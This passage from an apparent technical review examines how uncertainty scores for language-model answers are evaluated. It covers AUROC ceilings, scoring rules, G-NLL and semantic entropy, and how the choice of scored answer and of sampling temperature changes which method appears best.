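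The same reasoning applies to every pair of questions in a dataset, and ranking questions by expected accuracy puts every pair in the better order. No score that gives every answer to a question the same value can have a higher AUROC, even if its designer knows all the right answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) to predict expected accuracy, so it is an attempt to reach this maximum.

The maximum for a question-level score depends on how often the same question has both right and wrong samples. If the samples for each question are all right or all wrong, no right sample ties with a wrong one from the same question, and a question-level score could reach 1.0. A greedy test always meets this condition because it has only one label per question. Lin and colleagues report that the best possible AUARC on TriviaQA with OPT is 54.7% for question-level scores and 60.7% for answer-specific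 ones.

### The argument from scoring rules

Statisticians reach similar conclusions through scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives a measure of uncertainty from each of three proper rules.

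- The logarithmic rule gives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome.
- The Brier rule adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else.
- The zero-one rule gives a penalty of 0 if the forecast's most probable outcome occurred and 1 otherwise.

The uncertainty of a distribution is the average penalty it would receive if outcomes followed that same distribution. For the Australian question, the average is taken assuming that Canberra is right with probability 0.6, Sydney with 0.3 and Melbourne with 0.1.

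| Rule | Penalty if Canberra is right | Penalty if Sydney is right | Penalty if Melbourne is right | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.51 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Brier | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.54 |
| Zero-one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

The averages are the entropy, 1 minus the sum of squared shares (Brier), and 1 minus the largest share (zero-one). The zero-one average matches the score derived above for the greedy answer, and the Brier average matches the one for a single random sample. Entropy would be the best score if the label measured how surprising the right answer was under the model's distribution, but the usual test only marks an answer as right or wrong.

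Hofman and colleagues studied classifiers and concluded that when a system rejects its least certain predictions, the scoring rule behind its uncertainty measure should match the loss on the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) defines one rule as better aligned with a task than another if using its uncertainty measure leads to a lower expected loss on that task. The best measure can differ for other purposes. Mutual information, an entropy-based measure, performed best when Hofman and colleagues tested the detection of inputs unlike the training data.

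*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) applies scoring rules to language models. It starts with the expected penalty over the model's own outputs, averaged over all the models that the training data might plausibly have produced. This penalty has two parts: the first depends only on the distribution of the model in use, and the second measures how far that distribution differs from those of the alternative models. The second part is impractical to compute for models with billions of parameters, so the paper keeps only the first, as earlier work does.

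Under the logarithmic rule, the remaining part is the entropy over texts, or semantic entropy if the distribution is over meaning clusters. Under the zero-one rule, it is 1 − p(y\*|x), where y\* is the most probable text. Taking the negative logarithm of p(y\*|x) instead gives the same ranking and is easier to compute accurately. Finding y\* would mean searching an enormous number of possible texts, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer as an approximation. They call the resulting score G-NLL, short for greedy negative log-likelihood:

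G-NLL = −Σₜ ln (probability of the most probable token at step t)

A greedy answer with a probability of 0.54 has a G-NLL of 0.62. Computing the score requires access to token probabilities, but no sampling or clustering.

Another argument for G-NLL is that it is easier to estimate than entropy. Entropy depends on the whole distribution, including rare texts that a small sample will probably miss, whereas estimating G-NLL only requires finding one text with close to the highest probability. Aichberger and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples needed for each task. If the texts within 0.5 nats of the most probable one have a combined probability of 0.3, 10 samples are enough to find one of them with 95% probability. For entropy, if log-probabilities range over 20 nats, the corresponding bound for an error of at most 0.5 nats is about 2,950 samples. These are worst-case guarantees,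 so real estimates of entropy may need far fewer. In a simulation with 20 possible tokens and texts of four tokens, greedy decoding usually gave an accurate estimate of the highest probability, while entropy estimates still varied considerably after many samples.

Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on six models and three datasets, with the greedy answer as the scored answer. Its average AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the methods that used ten samples. The comparison was fair to those methods because the researchers tuned their sampling temperature on separate questions. G-NLL beat all of them in 10 of 12 comparisons with short answers, but in only 3 of 6 with full sentences.

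Variation in wording may contribute to the weaker results on sentences. G-NLL uses the probability of one text, whereas the best score for a greedy test is the share of the model's answers that have the same meaning as the greedy one. In the earlier example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the greedy text has a probability of 0.5, although 90% of the model's answers name Paris. G-NLL would rate this question as less trustworthy than one with only two possible texts, which disagree and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Aichberger and colleagues describe the version based on meanings, the maximum cluster probability, but leave investigating it to later work. It requires several samples, so it would take more computation than G-NLL.

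In a greedy test, G-NLL is both a question-level score and an answer-specific one, so its success does not settle which kind is better. In a further experiment on TriviaQA, the researchers replaced the probability of the greedy answer with that of a randomly sampled one, and the results were clearly worse. This fits the derivation for greedy tests, where the quantity to estimate is the chance that the greedy answer is right. The experiment does not show how G-NLL would perform if the tester scored random samples, because G-NLL would then give every sample for a question the same value.

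### When an answer's share is not its chance of being right

The derivations assume that a meaning's share equals its chance of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested a version of this assumption on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled answers at temperature 1, used another language model to reduce each to a short form, and took the share of the most common meaning as the model's confidence. They then checked whether, for example, the most common meaning was right 70% of the time when its share was 70%.

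The match was good for base models, which have only learned to predict text, when they answered in a word or a sentence. It was unreliable for models trained further to follow instructions, and for models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is due to how base models learn. If a model gave its leading answer a share of 70% but was right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by giving that answer less probability. Training should remove such an error if the model can tell, before it starts to write, how likely each meaning is. That is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning it has not yet written. Instruction training has goals other than predicting text, so it can undo the match.

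Chat systems usually have instruction training, so their shares may not be reliable probabilities. This need not affect a greedy test, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If answers with larger shares are more often right, and the relationship is the same for all questions, the largest share is still the best score even if it is consistently too high. Unreliable shares matter more when the test scores one random sample. If an answer with share p is right with probability f(p), the best question-level score is Σ pᵢ f(pᵢ) instead of the sum of squared shares, and the two scores may rank questions differently.

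Repeated errors, like the one about the Sahara, are more damaging because they distort answer share as well as entropy. A wrong answer that every sample gives has a share of 1. *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes that language models are prone to such errors. Suppose the pooled example had a third question, for which all ten samples gave the same wrong answer. There would then be 209 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the AUROC would fall from 0.75 to 0.36 for entropy and from 1.0 to 0.47 for answer share. The ceiling on question-level scores would rise to 0.88, because a score based on each question's expected accuracy would rank the new question last. The spread of the samples could not reveal that expected accuracy.

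Repeated errors are common on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy, computed from five samples per question, averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. Its AUROC for separating the two was only 0.58, while classifiers trained on the model's internal state reached 0.77 to 0.92. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle reveal some repeated errors, since a model might always give answers with the same wrong meaning but assign their text a low probability. But a right answer that can be worded in many ways may also have a low probability, so this signal would need separate testing.

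The assumption that only one meaning is right can fail too. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, in 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model that gives each year half the time has an entropy of 0.69, and each answer has a share of 0.5, although both are acceptable. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), which studies such questions, converts semantic entropy into a confidence that is 1 at zero entropy and falls towards 0 as the entropy grows. A model that varied between several right answers would therefore receive a lower confidence than one that always gave the same answer.

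Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, compare hypothetical models answering "What is a date?", which could refer to a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. One model spreads its answers evenly over several acceptable meanings. Another spreads its answers just as evenly, but some of them are wrong, and its semantic entropy is the same as the first model's. A third model nearly always gives the same nonsensical answer, so its entropy is low.

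Ilia and Aziz's alternative, PROBAR, is the fraction of a model's samples that a separate judge considers adequate. It estimates expected accuracy, which sets the ceiling for question-level scores, and does not assume that only one meaning is right. They tested it with OPT models of four sizes, using ten samples per question. PROBAR had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on ambiguous questions about a passage, on next-word prediction, and, except with the 13-billion-parameter model, on ambiguous trivia questions. Bad clustering cannot explain the result, because semantic entropy still did worse than the automated version of PROBAR when people sorted the answers to 50 of the passage questions into meaning clusters by hand.

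On the passage questions, PROBAR had the advantage of a second language model as judge, which semantic entropy lacks. The judge, Mistral-Nemo, is newer than OPT, and it read the passage and assessed each answer independently. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of estimating a better quantity from the benefit of using a second model. PROBAR also did better on unambiguous passage questions, where variation in meaning should be a useful sign of error. Ilia and Aziz attribute this to its ability to detect confident errors, which requires information from the judge because the samples agree.

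## Which answer published tests score, and at what temperature

Ielanskyi and colleagues express the usual test of an uncertainty score as a formula:

ξ = Cor[ û(xᵢ, w; θᵤ), ¬c(y′ᵢ, yᵢ, xᵢ; θ_c) ], over questions i = 1, …, N

The first term, û, is the estimated uncertainty for question xᵢ and a model with parameters w. θᵤ stands for the settings of the uncertainty method, such as the number of samples. In the second term, c compares the generated answer y′ᵢ with the reference answer yᵢ and is 1 if they match. The ¬ reverses this, so that 1 means wrong. θ_c stands for the settings of c, such as how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Cor is a rank correlation, usually AUROC, so it depends only on the order of the uncertainties and not on their size.

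The generated answer y′ appears only in the second term. If the model answers "Sydney" to the Australian question instead of "Canberra", the mark changes but the uncertainty stays the same.

The formula includes settings for the uncertainty method and the marking rule, but none for how the model generates y′. A fuller version would add settings for the decoding rule and its temperature. Ielanskyi and colleagues also tabulate 14 earlier evaluation protocols, listing the task and marking rule of each but not which answer was scored or any temperature.

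### What the tests score

In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) explicitly define their uncertainty score, U(x), as a number that should rise with the probability that the greedy answer is a hallucination. The score, semantic structural entropy, is the entropy of a tree made by sorting sampled answers into clusters within clusters. They compute it from ten samples drawn at temperature 1 and generate the answer they grade at temperature 0. This is consistent because the greedy answer, like U(x), depends only on the question and the model. They also describe the greedy answer as the model's most confident one, but it does not always express the most probable meaning, as in the example where the greedy answer was Sydney but most samples meant Canberra.

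Farquhar and colleagues came close to this design, drawing ten samples at temperature 1 and scoring an answer sampled at 0.1. Sampling at 0.1 almost always gives the greedy answer when one token has a clear lead, but not when the top tokens have similar probabilities. In the Sydney example, the two most likely first tokens had probabilities of 0.35 and 0.30, so a temperature of 0.1 gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.82. The other 18% of answers would name Canberra, so the mark for this question could change from one run to the next.

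The low scoring temperature is also poorly suited to the errors the method is meant to find. Confabulations change from one run to the next, but an answer at temperature 0.1 rarely does. The samples at temperature 1 show whether the model confabulates on a question, while the test scores only whether its preferred answer is wrong. In the blog post on their paper, Farquhar and colleagues write that when semantic entropy is high, "your question is likely to lead to wrong answers". This claim concerns expected accuracy, but the test marks only one answer per question.

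Kuhn and colleagues took their scored answer from beam search with five beams, which extends five partial answers at each step and keeps the five most probable results. They also switched on random sampling within the search, so the scored answer could differ between runs. They used neither greedy decoding nor a low temperature. Later authors sometimes overlook this. For example, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, describe the scored answer in the 2023 test as greedy.

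Lamb and colleagues tried scoring both the greedy answer and the answer from the meaning cluster with the highest confidence. The table compares these tests with others from the preceding sections.

| Study | Scored answer | Scoring temperature | Sampling temperature | Samples used by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, P(True) | One sampled answer | 1 | 1 | None, or 5 shown to the model |
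| Kadavath and colleagues, P(IK) | Whether most samples are right | 1 | Not applicable | None |
| Kuhn and colleagues | Beam search with random sampling | Not stated | 0.5 | 10 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | One low-temperature answer | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Greedy | 0 | Tuned on separate questions | 10, for the methods that need them |
| Chen and colleagues, Internal Confidence | Greedy | 0 | Not applicable | None |
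| Zhao and colleagues | Greedy | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Lamb and colleagues | Greedy | 0 | 0.5, 1 or learned | 10 |
| Lamb and colleagues | From the most confident cluster | Same as the samples | 0.5, 1 or learned | 10 |

Only Kadavath and colleagues scored answers drawn at temperature 1 from the model's unaltered distribution. Lin and colleagues, whose paper is not in the table, also scored more than one answer per question. They reported different AUARC ceilings for question-level and answer-specific scores, which is possible only if some questions had both right and wrong answers.

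Samples from different studies differ more than their temperatures suggest, because studies can also restrict which tokens are drawn. Zhao and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a total of 0.95 and restricted each draw to the 20 most probable tokens. Restrictions like these remove rare answers without any change in temperature. For the Australian question, nucleus sampling with a total of 0.9 drops Melbourne, which lowers the entropy at temperature 1 from 0.90 to 0.64, close to the 0.59 that unrestricted sampling gives at temperature 0.5.

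### Three temperatures

A test can involve three separate temperatures, although many papers use the word without saying which they mean.

- The **scoring temperature** controls how the model generates the answer that the tester marks.
- The **sampling temperature** controls how it generates the samples that go into the score.
- The **rescaling temperature** changes the probabilities assigned to text that already exists. A tester can take ten finished answers and recompute the probability of each as if the model had run at another temperature.

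Raising one of them while holding the others fixed has the following effects, as long as the scored answer is not chosen from the samples.

| Temperature raised | Accuracy of scored answers | Diversity of samples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Usually falls | No change | Can rise or fall |
| Sampling | No change | Rises | Usually rises at first, then falls |
| Rescaling | No change | No change | Can change, but only for scores that use token probabilities |

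AUROC measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, so less accurate answers need not lower it. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with one answer at a share of 0.9 and another at 0.1. The other half are hard, and the leading answer to each has a share of 0.5. As in the earlier derivations, each answer's chance of being right equals its share. The score gives all easy questions one value and all hard questions a higher one.

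If the tester marks greedy answers, 90% are right on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. Easy questions account for 64% of the right answers (0.9/1.4) and 17% of the wrong ones (0.1/0.6). For a score with only two values, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between those proportions, which here gives 0.74.

What happens when the tester marks one sample at temperature 1 depends on the remaining answers to the hard questions.

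| Remaining answers to hard questions | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, one sample | AUROC, greedy | AUROC, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers with shares of 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| One answer with a share of 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Accuracy falls in both cases. AUROC rises in the first because sampling adds most of its errors on hard questions, where the score already indicated that errors were likely. In the second, a hard question has a single competing answer with probability 0.5, so a sampled answer is as likely to be right as the greedy one. Sampling therefore adds errors only on easy questions, and AUROC falls.

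If the scored answer is generated separately, the sampling temperature doesn't affect which answers are right, but it does affect how well the uncertainty score distinguishes between questions. At very low temperatures, nearly all samples agree, so most questions get the same score. At very high temperatures, samples disagree on every question, and many are nonsense. The best temperature is somewhere in between and may differ between models.

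Rescaling has no effect on discrete semantic entropy, which is computed only from counts of answers, but it can change the order of scores that use probabilities. Suppose the greedy answer to one question is a single token with probability 0.60, and its only rival has 0.40. The greedy answer to a second question has probability 0.55, and 45 rivals have 0.01 each. A rescaling temperature of 0.5 raises the first answer's probability to 0.69 and the second's to 0.99, which reverses their order.

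If the same temperature setting controls both the scored answer and the samples, lowering it makes the scored answers more accurate and the samples less diverse. It may also rescale the probabilities that some scores use. A higher AUROC could then come from better samples, a different set of errors, or the new probabilities. To avoid this ambiguity, a tester can generate the scored answer once and vary only the samples. A tester can also keep the samples fixed and mark both a greedy answer and a randomly sampled one.

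### Why the samples cannot come from temperature 0

At a sampling temperature of 0, every sample is the greedy answer. Every question then has one meaning cluster and a semantic entropy of 0, and the average similarity between its samples is 1. All of these scores tie every right answer with every wrong one, so their AUROC is 0.5 for any model. Answer share has the same problem if the scored answer is greedy, because it is then 1 for every question. If the scored answer is drawn at temperature 1, its share is 1 when it matches the greedy samples and 0 when it doesn't, so the share still carries some information.

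Temperatures just above 0 are nearly as bad as 0 when there are only ten samples. For the Australian question, with the same token probabilities as before, the chance that all ten samples name Canberra is about 99% at a temperature of 0.1, 9% at 0.5 and 0.6% at 1. At 0.1, this question would almost always have an entropy of 0, the same as a question the model answers with certainty. Only questions on which two tokens are almost equally probable would have a noticeably higher entropy.

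Scores that need no samples, such as G-NLL, P(IK) and Internal Confidence, do not have this problem. A comparison at a sampling temperature near 0 would therefore favour them for a reason unrelated to their quality under normal use.

### The temperature experiments of 2023

Kuhn and colleagues were the first in this line of work to choose the temperature carefully. They found that 0.5 was the best temperature for semantic entropy on both TriviaQA and CoQA. It was also best for a baseline they called normalised entropy, which is entropy over texts with each answer's log-probability divided by its length. They pointed out that Kadavath and colleagues had computed their entropy baseline at temperature 1, which would have made that baseline look considerably weaker.

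They explained the best temperature as a balance between the diversity of the samples, which rises with temperature, and their accuracy, which falls. More diverse samples cover more of the meanings the model assigns some probability to, while more accurate models are typically better at estimating their uncertainty. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average overlap in wording between pairs of samples.

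The paper's explanation is incomplete because it does not make clear whether the scored answer came from beam search at every temperature or was generated at each new temperature. If it always came from beam search, its accuracy could not have changed, so the reported fall in accuracy must be in the samples. Less accurate samples could still lower AUROC, since nonsensical samples are weak evidence of what the model knows. If the scored answer was also generated at each new temperature, part of the change in AUROC came from changes in which answers were marked correct. The optimum at 0.5 is therefore a finding about one experimental set-up with models from 2022, not a general rule for sampling.

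Another of their experiments gives better evidence that diversity matters. They replaced ordinary samples with samples from beam search, which concentrates on probable texts. Diversity fell from 0.490 to 0.258 and AUROC from 0.758 to 0.735. If they chose the scored answer by their default procedure, that answer was the same in both conditions and only the samples differed.

### Learning the temperature

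Lamb and colleagues tested whether a temperature learned from data would do better than the fixed values of 0.5 and 1. They used the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each model and dataset, they fitted one temperature on about 60,000 questions so that the model's token probabilities better matched the reference answers. They chose the remaining settings on 2,000 further questions and tested on another 2,000, with ten samples for each question.

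Lamb and colleagues also tried more flexible methods. One predicts a separate temperature for each token, and another rescales and shifts the score of every word in the vocabulary. The single learned temperature generally did better than both. The researchers suggest that the more flexible methods adapt to filler words, which are frequent but have little to do with whether an answer is right.

Their cleanest comparison uses discrete semantic entropy and grades the greedy answer. Applying one temperature to every token never changes which token is most probable, so the greedy answer is the same in every column of the Qwen results below. The score is computed from counts of the sampled answers, not their probabilities, so the differences in AUROC come from which answers were sampled.

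| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Learned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| NQ | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised AUROC by 0.059 to 0.078, far more than the variation between the four runs. Learning the temperature gave a small further gain on TriviaQA and NQ and a larger one on SQuAD, but it requires tens of thousands of questions with answers, while the fixed settings need none.

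Another result from the same experiments casts doubt on these numbers' apparent support for the preference for 0.5. Lamb and colleagues measured the gap between the share of the leading cluster and how often that cluster was right. For Qwen on NQ, the average gap was 0.487 at temperature 1 and 0.319 at 0.5. Qwen gets only about a third of the NQ questions right, so a gap of 0.487 must come mainly from shares that are too high. Samples at lower temperatures agree more, which should raise the shares and widen the gap, but the gap narrowed. It also narrowed for Qwen on TriviaQA (0.308 to 0.165) and for Llama on NQ (0.356 to 0.158).

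The setting labelled 0.5 thus seems to have produced more varied samples than the setting labelled 1. The temperature may have been inverted somewhere in the procedure, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm this. Until someone explains the pattern, the experiment is strong evidence that AUROC depends on how the samples are drawn, but weak evidence that cooler samples are better. If the samples labelled 0.5 were more varied, the result would make sense for chat models, whose answers are often more uniform than their accuracy warrants.

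### Changing the scored answer

Lamb and colleagues argue that the greedy answer is ad hoc because it comes from a different procedure than the samples. They prefer to return an answer from the cluster in which the model is most confident. This is better if each cluster's share equals its chance of being right, as the earlier derivations assumed.

They compared the two choices for several versions of semantic entropy. The table shows AUROC for Qwen at the learned temperature for two of these versions. One counts the answers in each cluster, and the other adds up the answers' length-adjusted probabilities.

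| Dataset and version of semantic entropy | Greedy answer scored | Answer from the leading cluster scored |
|---|---|---|
| NQ, counts | 0.758 | 0.769 |
| NQ, probabilities | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| SQuAD, counts | 0.707 | 0.780 |
| SQuAD, probabilities | 0.717 | 0.704 |

Whether counting or probabilities work better depends on which answer is scored. On NQ, counting is ahead by 0.021 when the greedy answer is scored and behind by 0.026 when the answer comes from the leading cluster. On SQuAD, probabilities are slightly ahead for the greedy answer and well behind for the leading cluster's answer.

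The two columns differ in more than the scored answer, however. For the leading cluster, Lamb and colleagues drew up to four of its answers and marked the question as right if any of them matched the reference, a more generous rule than marking one greedy answer. Each version of the score also chose its own leading cluster, so the correctness marks may have differed between the two versions. The reversals show that the whole protocol can decide which method wins, but not how much of the effect comes from the scored answer.

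The greedy answer is sometimes the better choice. On SQuAD at temperature 1, counting gave an AUROC of 0.590 with the greedy answer and 0.569 with the leading cluster.

### A test that uses temperature instead of correctness

In *Inv-Entropy*, Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) used temperature to test an uncertainty score without marking any answers. To compute the score, they asked a question in several wordings, sampled answers to each, and measured how varied the wordings behind similar answers were. Their proposed test measure, Temperature Sensitivity of Uncertainty (TSU), is the percentage of questions for which the score rises each time the temperature does.

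The experiments ran GPT-3.5-Turbo on five datasets at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4, using paraphrases of each question. On TriviaQA, Inv-Entropy was higher at 1.4 than at 0.3 for 93% of questions and rose at every step for 19%. Semantic entropy was higher at 1.4 than at 0.3 for 26% and rose at every step for 4%. That 4% is about what chance would produce, since four unrelated random numbers are in rising order one time in 24.

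The low figure for semantic entropy is partly due to ties. With few samples, semantic entropy can take only a few distinct values, and Song and colleagues note that its values cluster around a few points. If all the samples agree at temperatures 0.3 and 0.7, the entropy is 0 at both, and TSU counts the question as a failure, even though 0 is a reasonable score at both temperatures for a question the model can answer easily.

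More basically, TSU measures whether a score responds to randomness, not whether it predicts errors. A program that ignored the question and reported the temperature would get 100%, but its AUROC at any one temperature would be 0.5, because it would give every question the same value. The sweep also doesn't show which of the four temperatures gives the best AUROC, and it doesn't score any answers.

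### Does temperature change which method wins?

Studies that report results at only one temperature rely on the assumption that another temperature would move all the methods' scores up or down together and leave their order the same. Some evidence from closely related methods supports this. When Lamb and colleagues graded greedy answers, four versions of semantic entropy had AUROCs within 0.005 of each other on every dataset, both at temperature 1 and at 0.5, and all four rose together between the two settings.

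The assumption fails for methods that respond differently to the samples. On CoQA, Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy performed better than normalised entropy at low temperatures and worse at high ones. They traced the reversal to the clustering, which was unreliable on the nonsense the model produced at a temperature of 1.5. Normalised entropy does not need clusters, so it was unaffected. One could reply in the assumption's defence that nobody would deploy a model at 1.5, and that the order held at the temperatures people use.

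That reply does not cover comparisons between methods that use samples and methods that do not. Changing the sampling temperature raised the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy on TriviaQA from 0.755 to 0.833, but it could not have changed G-NLL, which uses only the greedy answer. In the experiments of Aichberger and colleagues, G-NLL beat discrete semantic entropy by 0.014 on average. The models and datasets were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a shift of 0.078 is more than five times that lead. Aichberger and colleagues avoided the problem by tuning the sampling temperature. Without such tuning, a ranking of the two kinds of method may reflect the chosen temperature more than the methods.

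The scoring temperature can also reverse a ranking, as the earlier two-question calculation showed. No experiment described here varies the scoring temperature while keeping the samples and the marking rule fixed. The assumption is therefore reasonable for similar methods at moderate sampling temperatures, but untested or wrong elsewhere.

### What a study needs to report

A reader can interpret an AUROC only with enough detail to know what the score was predicting and how the samples arose:

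- how the model generated the scored answer, including its temperature, and whether the answer was also one of the samples;
- the number of samples, their temperature, and any restriction to the most probable tokens;
- whether the probabilities in the score were rescaled, and at what temperature;
- how the tester chose these settings, and on which questions;
- the accuracy of the scored answers and the rule for marking them.

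Answer share depends on whether the scored answer is one of the samples. If it is one of ten samples, its share is at least 0.1, because the answer counts towards its own cluster. A separately generated answer can have a share of 0, which is a clear sign that the model would not normally give it.

A tester can make a method look better than it is by choosing settings that favour it. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed this for marking rules. G-NLL was among the three best methods on 38% of the benchmarks under a fixed reference rule, and on 69% when they picked the rule that suited it best. Even answer length, a crude stand-in for uncertainty, rose from 31% to 56%. A tester could choose the scored answer and the temperatures to favour a method in the same way, but choosing them on separate questions before the test removes most of that freedom.

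Marking also adds noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04 with one language model as the judge, and that using four judges roughly halved it. A difference of 0.02 between two temperatures is therefore hard to interpret if a single judge marked the answers once.

A study should also say whether a high value of each score means that an answer should be trusted or distrusted. Song and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.333 and 0.360 on all five datasets for kernel language entropy, a variant of semantic entropy that allows for partial similarity between answers. Zhao and colleagues report averages between 0.69 and 0.81 for the same method with other models. Because Song and colleagues' results are well below chance on every dataset, they suggest a reversed sign. Correcting it would turn 0.333 into 0.667, above their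 0.579 for semantic entropy on the same dataset.

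## Scores built for one particular answer

The entropy for the Australian question is 0.90 whether the answer being scored is "Canberra", which appeared in six of the ten samples, or "Melbourne", which appeared in only one. Several methods give these two answers different scores. The calculations use the same ten samples as before and some invented probabilities that match the sample counts, with each word counted as one token.

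| Text | Times sampled | Probability of the text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| It is Canberra | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| The capital is Canberra | 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| It's Sydney | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

### Repetition

The simplest answer-specific score is the fraction of samples that agree with the answer. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, call this repetition. They drew ten samples from Google's PaLM at a temperature of 0.5 and counted how many matched the greedy answer exactly, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The same method can score any other answer.

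Exact matching gives "Canberra" a repetition of 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1. It also gives "The capital is Canberra" only 0.1, because no other sample uses that exact wording. Counting by meaning raises all three wordings of Canberra to 0.6, their answer share. Cole and colleagues tried more flexible matching and found no meaningful improvement, probably because their prompts led the model to reply in a few words.

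Cole and colleagues contrast repetition with diversity, which is 1 minus the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples. Despite its name, diversity is a confidence score, so it is 0 if every sample is different. For the Australian question, it is 0.4 if we count distinct texts and 0.7 if we count distinct meanings, whichever answer the user receives. They warn that it depends heavily on the number of samples. A hundred samples with the same three meanings would raise it from 0.7 to 0.97, although the model would be no more certain.

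Repetition has a different problem with small samples. If the model's true share for Canberra is 0.6, the count from ten samples will be from four to eight about 90% of the time. The count also has only eleven possible values, so many answers in a large test will tie.

A low share can also come from an unclear question. Cole and colleagues use the example "Where does the new fallout game take place?", which could refer to *Fallout 76*, set in Appalachia. They had the model write out an interpretation before answering, then counted agreement between the final answers regardless of interpretation. If the model chose *Fallout 76* in half its samples and answered Appalachia in 80% of those, that answer's repetition would be 0.4, assuming no other interpretation led to it. If the user had named the game, the answer's share would be 0.8.

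*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) counts the samples that do not contradict the answer, rather than those that agree with it. An entailment classifier, like the one used for clustering in semantic entropy, marks two answers as contradictory if it gives contradiction a higher probability than entailment and neutrality combined. "Canberra" and "Melbourne" still score 0.6 and 0.1, but the vague reply "a city in Australia" scores 1 because it contradicts none of the ten samples.

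### Degree

Lin and colleagues replace the yes-or-no comparison with a similarity between 0 and 1, written a(sᵢ, sⱼ) for samples sᵢ and sⱼ. It may depend on the order of the two answers, so they average both directions:

wᵢⱼ = [a(sᵢ, sⱼ) + a(sⱼ, sᵢ)] / 2

The degree of an answer, Dⱼ, is the sum of its similarities to all m samples, including itself. Degree comes from the theory of networks, where it measures how well connected a point is. The confidence in the answer and the uncertainty of the question are:

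C_Deg(x, sⱼ) = Dⱼ / m

U_Deg(x) = Σⱼ (m − Dⱼ) / m²

Suppose that similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, and that the clusters have sizes n₁, n₂ and so on. An answer in cluster c has a similarity of 1 to each of the n_c members of its own cluster and 0 to everything else. Its degree is therefore n_c, and its confidence is its answer share:

C_Deg = n_c / m = p_c

The uncertainty requires the sum of all m degrees. Cluster c has n_c members, each with a degree of n_c, so it contributes n_c² to the sum. This gives:

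U_Deg = (m² − Σ n_c²) / m² = 1 − Σ p_c²

For the Australian question, the confidences are 0.6 for Canberra and 0.1 for Melbourne. The squared cluster sizes are 36, 9 and 1, so the uncertainty is 1 − 46/100 = 0.54. These values match the best scores derived earlier for randomly sampled answers.

Graded similarity helps when answers partly agree. In the BSkyB example, "1 October 1998" implies "1998", but "1998" does not imply the exact date. If the similarity is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, w is 0.5. With five samples of each answer, strict clustering gives each answer a share of 0.5, while degree gives each (5 + 2.5)/10 = 0.75.

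Lin and colleagues compared three ways of computing the similarity and found that this choice mattered more than how they turned similarities into a score.

- **Shared words.** Jaccard similarity is the number of words two answers have in common, divided by the number of distinct words in both together. It is fast but ignores word order and negation. "The capital is Canberra" has a similarity of 0.25 to "Canberra" and 0.6 to "The capital is Sydney".
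- **Entailment.** The similarity is the probability a classifier assigns to one answer implying the other.
- **Absence of contradiction.** The similarity is 1 minus the probability of contradiction.

The third choice can count irrelevant answers as agreement. Lin and colleagues show ten replies to a question about why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, including "a large flock of birds" and the unfinished "because they were". Few of the replies contradict one another, so the contradiction version indicated low uncertainty, whereas the entailment version indicated high uncertainty.

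Suppose that an entailment classifier gives the following probabilities for the Australian samples. They will also be needed for a later method.

| Pair of answers | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same city | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Different cities | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

With the first column as the similarity and each answer counted as a match for itself, the confidence in Canberra is (6 × 0.94 + 4 × 0.02)/10 = 0.57, and the confidence in Melbourne is (0.94 + 9 × 0.02)/10 = 0.11. Both are close to the answer shares because the classifier is nearly certain about every pair.

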